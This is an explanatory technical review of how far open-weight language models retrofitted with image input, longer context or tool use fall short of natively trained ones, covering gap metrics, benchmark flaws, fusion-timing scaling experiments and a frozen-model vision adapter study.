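# Retrofitted and natively trained multimodal, long-context and tool-using language models: how large is the performance gap?

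## What counts as a retrofit, and how is its gap to a native model measured?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. People often extend these models by attaching an image encoder so that they accept pictures, increasing the length of text they can take in, training them to call other programs, or adding speech. A retrofit is a capability that someone other than the developer adds in this way to a released model. A native model is one whose developer trained the capability in before releasing that version. The gap between the two matters most to the developer, because nobody can recall published weights, and tests before release don't cover capabilities that users add later.

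### The parts, and the ways of training them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) reports using 15.6 trillion tokens to pretrain a model with 405 billion parameters. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts at once. The effective context length, which is the length of input the model can use reliably, can be much shorter.

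Training can continue after that. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction on new data, such as longer documents or text mixed with images. Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts paired with the desired answers, and counts errors only on the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and its weights are adjusted to favour those that earn a high reward, for instance for solving a maths problem correctly. Distillation means taking the training examples from the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one.

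Adding image input to a language model requires extra parts. One is a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into a sequence of vectors. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, the encoder divides a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into a grid of 27 by 27 patches and outputs 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers each. The language model takes vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a small trained module called a projector converts them. The 729 converted vectors then replace an image placeholder in the text, and the language model processes them like text tokens. They also take up 729 places in the context window. A projector is the simplest kind of adapter, which is any small trained module between an encoder and a language model.

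Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole assembly in one line. For an image x and a question q,

p(answer | x, q) = f([P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where E is the encoder, P the projector, emb the language model's ordinary table of token vectors, and f the language model, which receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence. In their main experiment E has about 400 million parameters, f has 743 billion and P has 50 million. Only P learns. The encoder and the language model are frozen, meaning that their weights stay unchanged throughout. The training itself used most of the methods above: supervised fine-tuning on 131,072 conversations whose text came from another model that does accept images (so, distillation), then reinforcement learning on 16,384 maths problems rendered as pictures, with half of the reward for the right answer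 and the rest for its form.

Some retrofits need no new components. Extending the context window and adding function calling (producing a structured request that a program can execute) involve only text, and developers train the model's existing weights. The same is true of much agentic work, where a model makes many such calls to reach a goal. The training data for agentic work are often agent trajectories, which are recorded sequences of a model's actions and their results.

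### Where the line runs

The definitions above depend on who did the training and whether it came before the release, not on the method, because developers and outsiders use many of the same methods. Llama 3, for example, reached its 128,000-token window in the final stages of pretraining. Meta added tool use in post-training, though the Llama Team describes the models as "natively" supporting it. For images and speech, Meta trained encoders and adapters and deliberately left the language model's weights unchanged, as an outsider with a downloaded copy would. A release built that way counts as native because Meta did the work, while the same adapter trained by an outsider would be a retrofit.

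Many researchers define "native" more strictly. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines a native model as one trained from scratch on all modalities at once, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. *More Than Seeing* (2026) and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) also use this strict definition, and the latter notes that most vision-language models instead join two pretrained networks with a light projection layer. Under the strict definition, many vision models that developers train themselves are not native.

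An, Lu and colleagues (2026) define "native" more broadly in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*. Their test is how deeply image features enter the network. They count Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Kimi K2.5 as native but exclude encoders attached to a frozen backbone (the text model that receives the new capability). They acknowledge that the design space is "insufficiently defined", and Meta's image adapter is hard to classify by their criteria. It feeds image features in through cross-attention layers, which they give as an example of native design, but it leaves the backbone frozen, which they treat as a sign that a model is not native.

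*InternVL3* (2025) is also hard to classify. It uses "native multimodal pre-training" to mean a single stage that mixes images with text and updates every parameter. But according to the summary in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), the recipe starts by loading pretrained weights for both the encoder and the language model. If a group applies this recipe to a language model released by someone else, the result is a very thorough retrofit under the definition used here.

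"Early fusion" and "late fusion" also vary in meaning. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), early fusion means that multimodal training begins at the first step, and late fusion means that it follows a text-only phase. Shukor and colleagues use the terms for architecture, with early fusion meaning that there is no separate vision encoder. They train both designs from scratch, so by their definition a model can be both late-fusion and native. The definition based on timing is the useful one for retrofits, since a retrofit always starts after text training is over.

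### Timing and resources

A retrofit may score below a native model because the capability was added too late, after the weights had adapted to text, or because whoever added it had less data, compute and skill than the native model's developer.

Pulling these apart takes three scores. Let A be the score of a model that its developer trained on images from the start, B the score when the same developer adds images late with the same data and compute, and C the score when an outsider adds them late. Then

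A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

and the first bracket is the effect of timing, the second the effect of resources. A comparison between a community model and a developer's flagship supplies only two of the three. Often it is not even A that the flagship supplies. If the developer also added vision late, the comparison is between B and C, timing hardly enters into it, and the gap is nearly all resources.

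Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of timing or resources by holding the other fixed. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* treats timing as the number of text-only tokens that come before the multimodal ones, with early fusion at zero. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) holds resources fixed. The researchers pretrained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text, then added vision by several recipes, giving each the same compute. This degree of control limits model size. The models of Shukor and colleagues have 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, and applying such results to a model a hundred times larger is an extrapolation.

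Forecasts need to separate the gap caused by adding a capability late from the gap caused by having fewer resources. A gap caused by timing would affect every retrofit, however well funded. A gap caused by resources shrinks as compute gets cheaper, and distillation shrinks it faster because the retrofitter can use what someone else paid to produce. Lee and colleagues, for example, took their vision encoder from one Kimi model and their training conversations from another.

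### The share recovered

A gap in points is hard to compare across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so it helps to express it as a fraction:

share recovered = (retrofit score − floor) / (native score − floor)

The floor is the score without the added capability. In a hypothetical example, a text model scores 40 on an image benchmark without seeing the images, a retrofit of that model scores 55, and the native model scores 80. The retrofit has gained 15 of the 40 points between the floor and the native model's score, so the share recovered is 15/40 = 0.375.

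Research on whether weak models can supervise strong ones uses the same ratio. Burns and colleagues introduced it there in 2023 as "performance gap recovered". The floor is the weak supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the score of a strong model trained on correct labels; *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula. The ratio is meaningless when the floor is above the ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out. In one of that paper's pairings, the floor was 0.894 and the ceiling was 0.891. The ratio is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a floor of 11.4%, a ceiling of 19.6% and a student model at 21.2%, which comes to 119.5% of the gap. Because the floor and ceiling are only 8.2 points apart, each point of the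 student's accuracy changes the result by about 12 percentage points.

For image benchmarks the choice of floor does most of the damage. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with their projector on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with pictures. Random guessing gets 12.2%. GLM-5.2 gets 42.3% with the images withheld (its blind score) and 56.8% with them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a native model scored 80:

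| Floor | Value | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0.71 |
| Random guessing | 12.2 | 0.66 |
| Blind score | 42.3 | 0.38 |

The last row is the relevant one, because the retrofit contributes nothing to the 42% of answers that the text model can already work out from the wording alone. The same study paired an adapter with a second language model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which scored about the same as GLM-5.2, at 56.9%. But its blind score was 39.7%, so the images added 17.2 points, compared with 14.5 for GLM-5.2.

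Other capabilities need their own floors. For a longer context window, the natural floor is the original model's score on a document cut to fit its window. For function calling, it is the released model's score with the tools described in its prompt and no further training. A floor of zero would make either retrofit look better than it is.

### Questions that need no image, and questions with wrong answers

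Vision-language models can answer many image-benchmark questions without seeing the image. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI team, January 2026) introduces DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of 33 image datasets. The team gave 27 models, all between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the text of each question without the picture. They then discarded the questions that too many models got right, which came to 254,146 of 471,120, or 53.95%. The share discarded was 72.07% for general questions, 47.77% for maths and 18.98% for spatial reasoning. One discarded question asks for the colour of a toilet, which a model can guess because most toilets are white.

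The 54% overstates how well any one model would score blind, because a single correct answer among the 27 models was enough to disqualify most open-ended questions. Two older datasets, VQA-v2 and OCR-VQA, also supply about two thirds of all the questions and dominate the average. The filter probably removed some multiple-choice questions because models guessed correctly. For four options, the team's example is a limit of six models, but more than six of 27 independent random guessers would be correct on about 53% of questions.

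Blind-solvable questions distort the share recovered less than they distort raw scores, provided that the floor is the blind score. In the invented example, the blind, retrofitted and native models answer 40, 55 and 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Adding 100 questions that all three get right changes their scores to 70%, 77.5% and 90%. The retrofit's score rises from 69% to 86% of the native score, but the share recovered stays at 0.375. That share is less precise, however, because the gap between the blind and native scores has halved, so the same sampling error in the scores has twice the effect.

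How much the images add varies a lot by subject. The DatologyAI team found that, averaged over its models, they added 60.2 points in counting but only 13.0 in maths. The gain in spatial reasoning was also small, at 14.9 points, which the team attributed to models guessing from the text. Low overall scores seem to be at least part of the reason, since most of the models answered under a quarter of the original spatial questions correctly even with the images.

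Faulty questions are rarer overall and very unevenly spread. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked the questions that all 27 models had failed against the images. It rejected 3.04% of the whole pool as mislabelled, ambiguous or too low in resolution, but 42.07% of the spatial questions and 24.3% of MMMU-Pro. It was told to reject questions when in doubt, which inflates these numbers. However, questions that at least one model had passed were not checked, so a wrong label stayed in if any model happened to match it. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.2 found the official answer wrong for 256 of 1,730 questions. If it was right about those, a model that solved everything correctly would score about 85%, only five points above a native model at 80%.

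Saturation of this kind makes the retrofit look better than it is. When a native model scores 97 and a retrofit 95 over a floor of 40, the share recovered is 0.96, even if the native model is far better at anything harder than the test. Choosing harder or more discriminating questions can widen the measured gap, sometimes drastically. On the original general questions, the small InternVL2-2B scored 63.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B 78.9%, a gap of 15 points. Removing blind-solvable and faulty items increased the gap to 18 points. On the final DatBench subset it was 51, because the last step favours questions that strong models get right and weak ones miss. Most of the extra spread therefore came from selection, and a gap measured on such a subset is a poor guide to the gap in ordinary use.

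Test settings can change a score as much as a retrofit does. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the average over the 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53% when the DatologyAI team removed the answer options and asked for free answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, versions of models that reason at length before answering scored about 37% higher in maths than their plain counterparts, relative to the plain score, and about 54% lower at reading text in images. Lee and colleagues allowed GLM-5.2 up to 131,072 tokens and their smaller models 6,144. They also replaced answers that the scoring program could not parse with random choices. On questions involving several images, they replaced 44.5% of GLM-5.2's responses, against 1.7% when the images were absent, so a good part of its 39.6% score there comes from random choices. A retrofit's score from one paper and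 a native score from the developer's announcement will usually differ in several of these settings, which makes the share recovered less reliable.

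## Does training on images from the start beat adding them later?

A team can avoid those mismatches by training all the models itself and scoring them the same way. Several groups have done this for image input, using small models and varying how much text each one processes before its first image. In the most tightly controlled of these experiments, starting images late caused no clear loss of visual ability as long as the late model got the same images, but it reduced text ability somewhat. The experiments that found large visual losses either gave the late models fewer images or kept text and images in mostly separate stages.

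Many of the results are losses rather than benchmark scores. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a body of text, usually one the model did not train on, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A drop of 0.1 nats means that p rises by about 10% on a typical token. Caption loss is the loss on an image's caption when the model is given the image.

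### Starting from a finished language model

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on up to 600 billion tokens, usually a mixture of 45% image captions, 45% interleaved documents (web pages with the pictures left in place) and 10% plain text. In their main comparison, models with and without a separate vision encoder performed about equally well. Loss scaled as compute to the power −0.049 in both designs. Models without an encoder had a small lead at small sizes, which faded as the models grew. After fine-tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 47.6% on five sets of image questions without an encoder and 46.8% with one. All the models trained on images from the first step, so this comparison doesn't test whether adding images later gives worse results.

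A smaller experiment in the same paper does address timing. It compared a model trained from scratch on the multimodal mixture with one that started from DCLM-1B, a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The from-scratch model was behind at first. It caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to 1 trillion to catch up on interleaved documents and plain text. The reason may be that captions are so short and formulaic that earlier text training helps little with them, while interleaved documents consist largely of ordinary prose.

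The team concludes that training natively could be more efficient, since 1 trillion tokens is less than the 2 trillion used to train DCLM-1B before images were added. That is correct for a developer who has to do all the training. For someone who downloads DCLM-1B, adding images later is more efficient, because the 2 trillion tokens of training are already done, while matching the result from scratch takes up to 1 trillion.

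*NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage for starting from a pretrained language model. The from-scratch model needed more than ten times as much data to reach a loss comparable to that of a model that started from the text model InternLM2-Base. It also wrote worse captions for new images, even after training on much more data. However, the experiment used only noisy image-caption pairs from the web as training data, so the from-scratch model had to learn language from captions. The team gives the poor quality and narrow range of that text as the likely cause. A developer building a native model would include ordinary text, so the tenfold figure mostly measures the value of already knowing a language.

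The tenfold figure is a ratio, so it also doesn't contradict the 100 billion tokens that Shukor and colleagues report for captions. Ten times a small amount of data can still be under 100 billion tokens.

The finished NaViL-2B model is not evidence on timing, because both it and its main comparison, InternVL-2.5-2B, added vision late, to the same finished 1.8-billion-parameter language model. Tian and colleagues call NaViL-2B native because they train its vision and language parts together. It averages 67.1 on seven general benchmarks, and InternVL-2.5-2B averages 67.0. The averages are level only because of MMVet, where NaViL-2B scores 78.3 and InternVL-2.5-2B scores 60.8. InternVL-2.5-2B is ahead on five of the other six benchmarks, and also on the average of seven further question sets, at 76.5 against 75.1.

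### A scaling law for the timing of images

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from quantities such as model size and amount of data. The one in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* covers early and late starts together. The researchers, at Noetra Corp., trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. Each had a pretrained vision encoder, and all the weights could change once images arrived. A run has a text-only phase of T tokens, followed by a mixed phase of M tokens in which a share R are image-caption tokens and the rest are text. In slightly simplified notation, the law is

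L = L₀ + A · D^(−α) ± B · ρ(R) · Φ(M)

with separate fitted values for caption loss and text loss.

L₀ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. The second term is ordinary learning, which brings the loss down as the effective amount of data, D, goes up. D counts each token according to how much it helps with the kind of loss in question:

D for captions = wT + (R + w(1 − R))M, with w = 0.013

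D for text = T + (vR + (1 − R))M, with v = 0.438

A text token is worth about 1.3% of a caption token for predicting captions, but a caption token is worth 44% of a text token for predicting text. Interleaved documents are closer to plain text. When they replaced captions, a text token was worth 1.34 interleaved tokens for predicting interleaved documents.

The last term is the shift, which represents competition between text and images. It has a minus sign for captions and a plus sign for text, because a mixture dense in images lowers caption loss and raises text loss. B is its maximum size. How much of that maximum applies depends on the mixture:

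ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

with k = 1.95 for captions and 0.105 for text. Raising the caption share from 45% to 78% takes ρ from 0.61 to 0.87 for captions, and from 0.08 to 0.27 for text. Most of the benefit to captions therefore comes early, while the damage to text stays small until images dominate and then grows quickly. Φ(M) starts at 0 when the first images arrive and rises towards 1 as mixed training goes on:

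Φ(M) = 1 − (1 + (kR + 1 − R)M/τ)^(−β)

where τ sets how soon the shift builds up and β how gradually. On runs that the team kept out of the fitting, the typical error was 0.008 nats for captions and 0.004 for text.

To cover different model sizes, the team added a term that falls as the number of parameters N grows, and let B vary with N. For captions, B shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.5), so quadrupling the model's size halves the shift, but for text B hardly changes with size.

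If the total amounts of text and captions are fixed, D is the same for early and late starts, because every token counts towards D at the same rate whenever it arrives. A late start moves text into the opening phase, which leaves less of it to accompany the captions and raises R. Under this law, timing matters only because a late start packs the images more densely into the final phase.

The law has no term that makes captions harder to learn after a longer text phase, and the curves from the 300-million-parameter model support this. The team trained the model on captions alone after text phases of different lengths. When they plotted caption loss against the number of caption steps, these runs fell onto nearly the same curve as a run that had started with captions, so earlier text training barely helped caption learning and did not hinder it. If this holds for larger models, it is good news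 for retrofitters, who cannot change when the text training happened but can choose how much text to mix with their images.

### The same images, earlier or later

The Noetra team tested these predictions at two sizes, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, with a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens. One step of training covers about a million tokens, and every run included about 25,000 steps' worth of captions. The results for the larger model were:

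| Text-only steps first | Caption share afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag (text) | MME (images) | GQA (images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 0.960 | 3.036 | 48.0% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| 16,000 | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0% | 71.2% | 41.6% |
| 24,000 | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% | 42.1% |

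Adding images later in training lowered the caption loss and raised the text loss, as the law predicts. The run that added images latest had a caption loss 0.159 nats lower than the run that added them earliest at 300 million parameters, and 0.095 nats lower at 1 billion.

The latest run is an extreme case because its final phase contained no text. The model's language ability collapsed, with a text loss of 5.854, far worse than any other in the table. Few retrofitters would choose such a mixture if they could change the language model's weights. The run with 24,000 text-only steps is a fairer example of a late start. Its caption advantage over the earliest run was 0.100 nats for the small model and 0.063 for the large one, so the advantage still shrank by more than a third from the small model to the large one. Its text penalty was 0.125 and 0.133 nats, compared with 2.9 and 2.8 for the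 text-free run.

The advantage shrank more slowly than the fitted exponent implies. The larger model has 4.1 times as many parameters, so a shift proportional to N^(−0.5) should have halved, but the measured advantage fell by 40%. Two model sizes are too few to tell which rate is right.

The lower caption loss did not lead to clearly better answers about images. These models had no instruction training, so *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* scores them by turning each question and possible answer into a statement and checking which statement the model gives the highest probability. The four runs at 1 billion parameters that included text throughout were within 0.6 points of one another on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, and within about one point on GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate. Noise could hide a real difference of that size. At 300 million parameters, delaying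 the images by just 4,000 steps lowered the GQA score from 41.0% to 36.9%, a bigger change than between the earliest and latest runs.

Reading documents may be an exception. The team also measured the models' perplexity on the correct answers to questions about scanned pages, where lower perplexity means better prediction. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 3.10 in the run that added images earliest to 2.67 in the run that added them after 24,000 text-only steps. At 300 million, it fell only from 3.88 to 3.78. The team considers the test imperfect for models like these.

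The team recommends early fusion because starting late reduces text ability and brings no reliable gain on image questions. For retrofits, the more important result is that starting late caused no reliable loss on image questions either. The sweep directly estimates A − B, the effect of timing. For vision, the estimate is close to zero at 1 billion parameters, with a margin of error of perhaps a few points.

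### Experiments in which delay hurt vision

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, starting with text only for the first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens. The remaining data was half text and half visual, with the visual half split between captioning images and generating them. After fine-tuning on image questions, models with a longer text-only phase scored lower on general questions, reading text and charts, and spatial perception. They were also worse at generating images. Their text scores improved slightly with a longer text-only phase, then levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

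In this experiment, the model that started on images later also got less visual data. Visual data made up half of the training mixture once it was introduced, so the model that started on images immediately got 500 billion visual tokens, while the one that first trained on 800 billion text tokens got 100 billion. A model with a fifth of the visual data would probably do worse on visual tasks whenever that data arrived. The results therefore combine the effects of less visual data and a later start, which cannot be separated.

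The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, may also have contributed. The Noetra team kept it constant after a short warm-up, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lowers it along a cosine curve by default. If the late models followed a single curve for the whole trillion tokens, the learning rate would have been at most about a tenth of its peak when images were added after 800 billion tokens.

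Another experiment in the paper does hold the amounts fixed, giving every model 50% text, 25% image understanding and 25% image generation data, again over 1 trillion tokens. One model trained on all three together, while the others trained on them in three separate stages, in each of the six possible orders. Training on everything together gave better visual results than any of the orders, including those that began with text. Keeping 12.5% of the earlier data in each new stage improved the staged models slightly, but they remained well behind.

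This is better evidence that scheduling matters, but the schedules are harsher than a sensible retrofit. In the strict versions, the model gets no more text once it starts learning about images, much like the text-free run in the Noetra sweep. Some orders also put image understanding in the middle, so the model can forget it during the next stage.

The researchers attribute the losses to "vision laziness", in which a model already strong in language relies on it and makes less use of the image. To test this, they took text models at the same five stages of training and trained each on the same 200 billion further tokens, half text and half visual. Only the amount of earlier text training varies, so this design is much closer to a retrofit. Models with more earlier text training produced weaker activations (smaller internal values) in the part of the network reserved for image tokens. They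 also gave image tokens less weight in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs some tokens more heavily than others.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* took these measurements inside the network and gives no benchmark scores for this set of models. Weaker activations need not mean worse answers, since a model that knows language well may need less from the image to answer correctly. The fall in attention is more worrying because, if it carries over to released models, retrofits would do worst on questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer. A benchmark full of questions that can be answered without the image would not reveal this weakness.

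In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers fixed the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. Adding text raised scores on all four groups of image questions, especially those that require knowledge or reading text and charts. Under the fusion law, a text token is worth only 1.3% of a caption token, but that figure applies to predicting captions. Answering questions about an image also takes language and general knowledge, which a downloaded language model already has before it is retrofitted.

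### What native training does to text

The Noetra sweep suggests that mixing images in early protects text ability. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, reports text scores under native training in more detail. The team trained a family of models on 250 billion tokens of text and added 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from the start. With those respective amounts, the largest model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, averaged 44.77, 45.50, 45.21 and 46.03 over 16 text benchmarks.

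The images did no visible harm, but the small gains are uncertain. In the run with 25 billion multimodal tokens, the average rose from 44.48 to 45.50 between the last two checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst of the four models. The researchers also report better spatial reasoning on puzzles posed in words. On the full spatial test, the score rose from 35.95 for the text-only model to 41.43 for the model trained on the most images, but the text-only model had scored 40.28 one checkpoint earlier.

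A native model still needs more compute than a text-only model to reach the same text loss. The researchers estimate that total compute rises by 4.7% with 10 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, 9.8% with 20 and 16.9% with 30. Compute rises by a smaller percentage than the amount of data because the model also learns some language from the multimodal tokens. By the same estimates, a unit of compute used on multimodal data replaces between 0.37 and 0.50 of a unit used on text. That is close to the 0.44 in the fusion law, which is reassuring because the two teams used different architectures and data. But the study has no models that added images late, so the evidence that a late start is worse for text comes from the Noetra sweep.

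### From equal budgets to retrofits

An equal-budget comparison counts the text phase as part of the late model's training. In the Noetra run with 24,000 text-only steps, the mixed phase makes up 57% of the total, but if a retrofitter added 100 billion multimodal tokens to Llama 3's 15.6 trillion, those tokens would make up only 0.6%. Retrofitters don't run the text phase themselves, so a more useful measure for them is how good the model becomes for each token they train on. The comparisons with DCLM-1B and InternLM2-Base measure this directly, and in both the pretrained start was ahead until the from-scratch model had used much more data. Retrofitters can also download a vision encoder. When Shukor and colleagues started from pretrained parts, a model with a pretrained encoder kept an advantage on captions over an encoder-free model, and the gap was hard to close.

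Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training before they release a model, but the late-start Noetra models were still training at a constant rate when images were added. This difference may not matter much, since the Noetra team also tried lowering the rate in the text phase and found a negligible effect.

The amount of earlier text is a more serious difference. The 1-billion-parameter Noetra models had processed at most about 30 text tokens per parameter before their first image, compared with around 2,000 for DCLM-1B. If long training on text does make a network less able to take in images, the Noetra sweep may have used too little text to show it. The internal measurements in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* go up to about 500 text tokens per parameter, and the signs of weaker image use grew stronger with longer text training. The DCLM-1B comparison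 shows no obvious handicap even at around 2,000, but it measures loss, not answers to image questions.

The other large extrapolation is in model size, because the team fitted the law to models of up to 3.5 billion parameters. If the caption shift keeps shrinking at a rate between the fitted one and the slower measured one, the advantage of the latest start would fall from 0.095 nats at 1 billion parameters to between 0.01 and 0.02 at 70 billion. On this measure, timing would hardly matter for a large model. The law predicts no such decline in the text penalty, so anyone retrofitting a large model would still have to mix in plenty of text. The team also warns that the fitted values may not transfer to other data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that its main findings held for larger models, with 13.5 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens.

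Flagship models provide little evidence about which approach is better. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* cite Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, as an example of mixing in images early, but *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* cites it as an example of joining a pretrained language model to an encoder and training it further. Kimi K2.5's developers have published a comparison of adding images at different points in training, but according to *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, it covers overall performance and does not quantify the trade-off between text and vision.

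The timing experiments also involve retraining the language model itself, which many retrofitters cannot afford for a large model. They freeze the model instead and train only an adapter. This avoids the text penalty, but the adapter has to produce vectors that a network trained only on text can already use.

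## How much vision does a small adapter give a frozen language model?

Lee and colleagues added a small vision adapter to a frozen GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On MMMU-Pro, the adapter closed about 39% of the gap between GLM-5.2's score without images and the score of Kimi K2.6, a large natively multimodal model. The same method closed about 56% with the newer GLM-5.3. Basic visual perception remained much weaker. On BLINK, a set of short visual tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, GLM-5.2 with the adapter scored below a natively multimodal model with 2 billion parameters.

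The team works for Baseten, which hosts models for customers and would benefit if text-only models could cheaply accept images. The results therefore call for some caution, although the paper gives blind scores for the main ones and reports several tasks on which the adapter fails.

### Building the adapter

The vision encoder comes from Kimi K2.6, whose own projector suits only Kimi's language model, because other models arrange their token vectors differently. Lee and colleagues therefore began by translating from one arrangement to the other. The two vocabularies share 95,369 tokens, and each shared token t has a vector e_t in the Kimi model and another vector e′_t in the new one. The team looked for the matrix W and vector c that minimise

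Σ ‖W e_t + c − e′_t‖²

over all the shared tokens. If the map carries Kimi's vector for "dog" to the new model's vector for "dog", it may also carry Kimi's image vectors to a useful place. The last layer of Kimi's projector is linear, with the form W₂h + b₂, so the team could build the translation into it without adding any parameters:

W(W₂h + b₂) + c = (WW₂)h + (Wb₂ + c)

The fit takes minutes on one GPU but is poor. For the Qwen3 models, which the team also tested, the squared error was still 77 to 89% of the error from a map that always outputs zero. The translation gives the projector only a rough starting direction, and the projector still has to be trained.

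In the first training stage, the projector learned from the 131,072 conversations that Kimi K3, a later Kimi model, wrote about images from 13 public sources. The Qwen3 runs made two passes through this data, for a total of at most 1.3 billion tokens. Every answer in the data follows an empty reasoning block, so the projector learned to make the language model answer immediately, and the models often did not reason even when asked to.

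Reinforcement learning on the rendered maths problems, which a model can't solve without reading the picture, fixed this. Training a projector can change whether a frozen language model reasons because the model receives the image vectors as part of its prompt, and they can work like an instruction. The team points out that a stronger instruction in the prompt could override them.

Together, the experiments used about 4,800 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and 1,060 on newer ones, not counting failed and preliminary runs. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost less than $20,000.

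### Scores with and without the image

| Test | Questions | Guessing | GLM-5.2 blind | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron-3-Ultra blind | Nemotron-3-Ultra with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU | 805 | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 793 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 1,108 | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

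The scores are percentages, with a margin of error of 2.3 to 3.4 points. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, earlier systems with frozen language models, scored only 34.0% and 27.6% on MMMU, the easier predecessor of MMMU-Pro. GLM-5.2 scores 71.4%, but much of its lead over those systems doesn't come from vision, since it scores 63.6% without the images.

The images help where they contain information that the question doesn't repeat. In accounting, GLM-5.2's score rose from 36.7% without images to 56.7% with them, while in art it fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. The samples are small, and the fall in art probably amounts to two questions.

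The effect of images varied similarly across BLINK tasks. Images added 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but only 4.1 on locating objects. They lowered GLM-5.2's score by 14.1 points on relative reflectance, which asks which of two marked surfaces is darker. A frozen Qwen3-32B with its own adapter scored 41.0% on that task, compared with 28.4% for GLM-5.2, so a larger language model can make worse use of visual input.

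On questions with several images, GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points, partly because of the large number of unreadable answers mentioned earlier. If the random choices that replaced them were right 37.1% of the time, GLM-5.2 got about 42% of the remaining questions right, which is still close to guessing. Lee and colleagues blame the training data, which contained only single images, and conclude that comparison across images doesn't emerge at any model size. That conclusion doesn't fit well with their result for Nemotron-3-Ultra, which gained 8.8 points on the same questions, well outside the margin of error, even though the scoring program replaced 30% of its answers with random choices.

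With the same recipe, GLM-5.3 scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9% without, a gain of 21.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.5 to 23.6). This makes it unlikely that the task itself limits scores, as the team argues because two unrelated language models came within 0.1 points of each other. The score without images hardly changed between the two GLM versions, so the newer model seems to make better use of the images, though the test settings also differed slightly and each adapter comes from a single training run.

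Tests of GLM-5.3 with altered images also provided a check on the blind score. Moderate noise and changes in brightness or colour made no clear difference, but very heavy noise lowered the score to 41.3%, almost exactly the score with no image.

### Smaller language models

The cleanest evidence on size comes from four Qwen3 models, which all received the same encoder, training data and settings.

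| Frozen model | MMMU-Pro before reinforcement learning | MMMU-Pro after | BLINK, one image, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.4 | 43.4 | 52.6 |

Blind scores are about level across the four models, so the rise on MMMU-Pro from 4B to 14B comes from better use of the images. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of the two smaller models by more than 5 points but barely helped the larger two. After the first stage, the 4B model reasoned before answering on only 19% of MMMU-Pro questions, while the 14B model did so on 81%.

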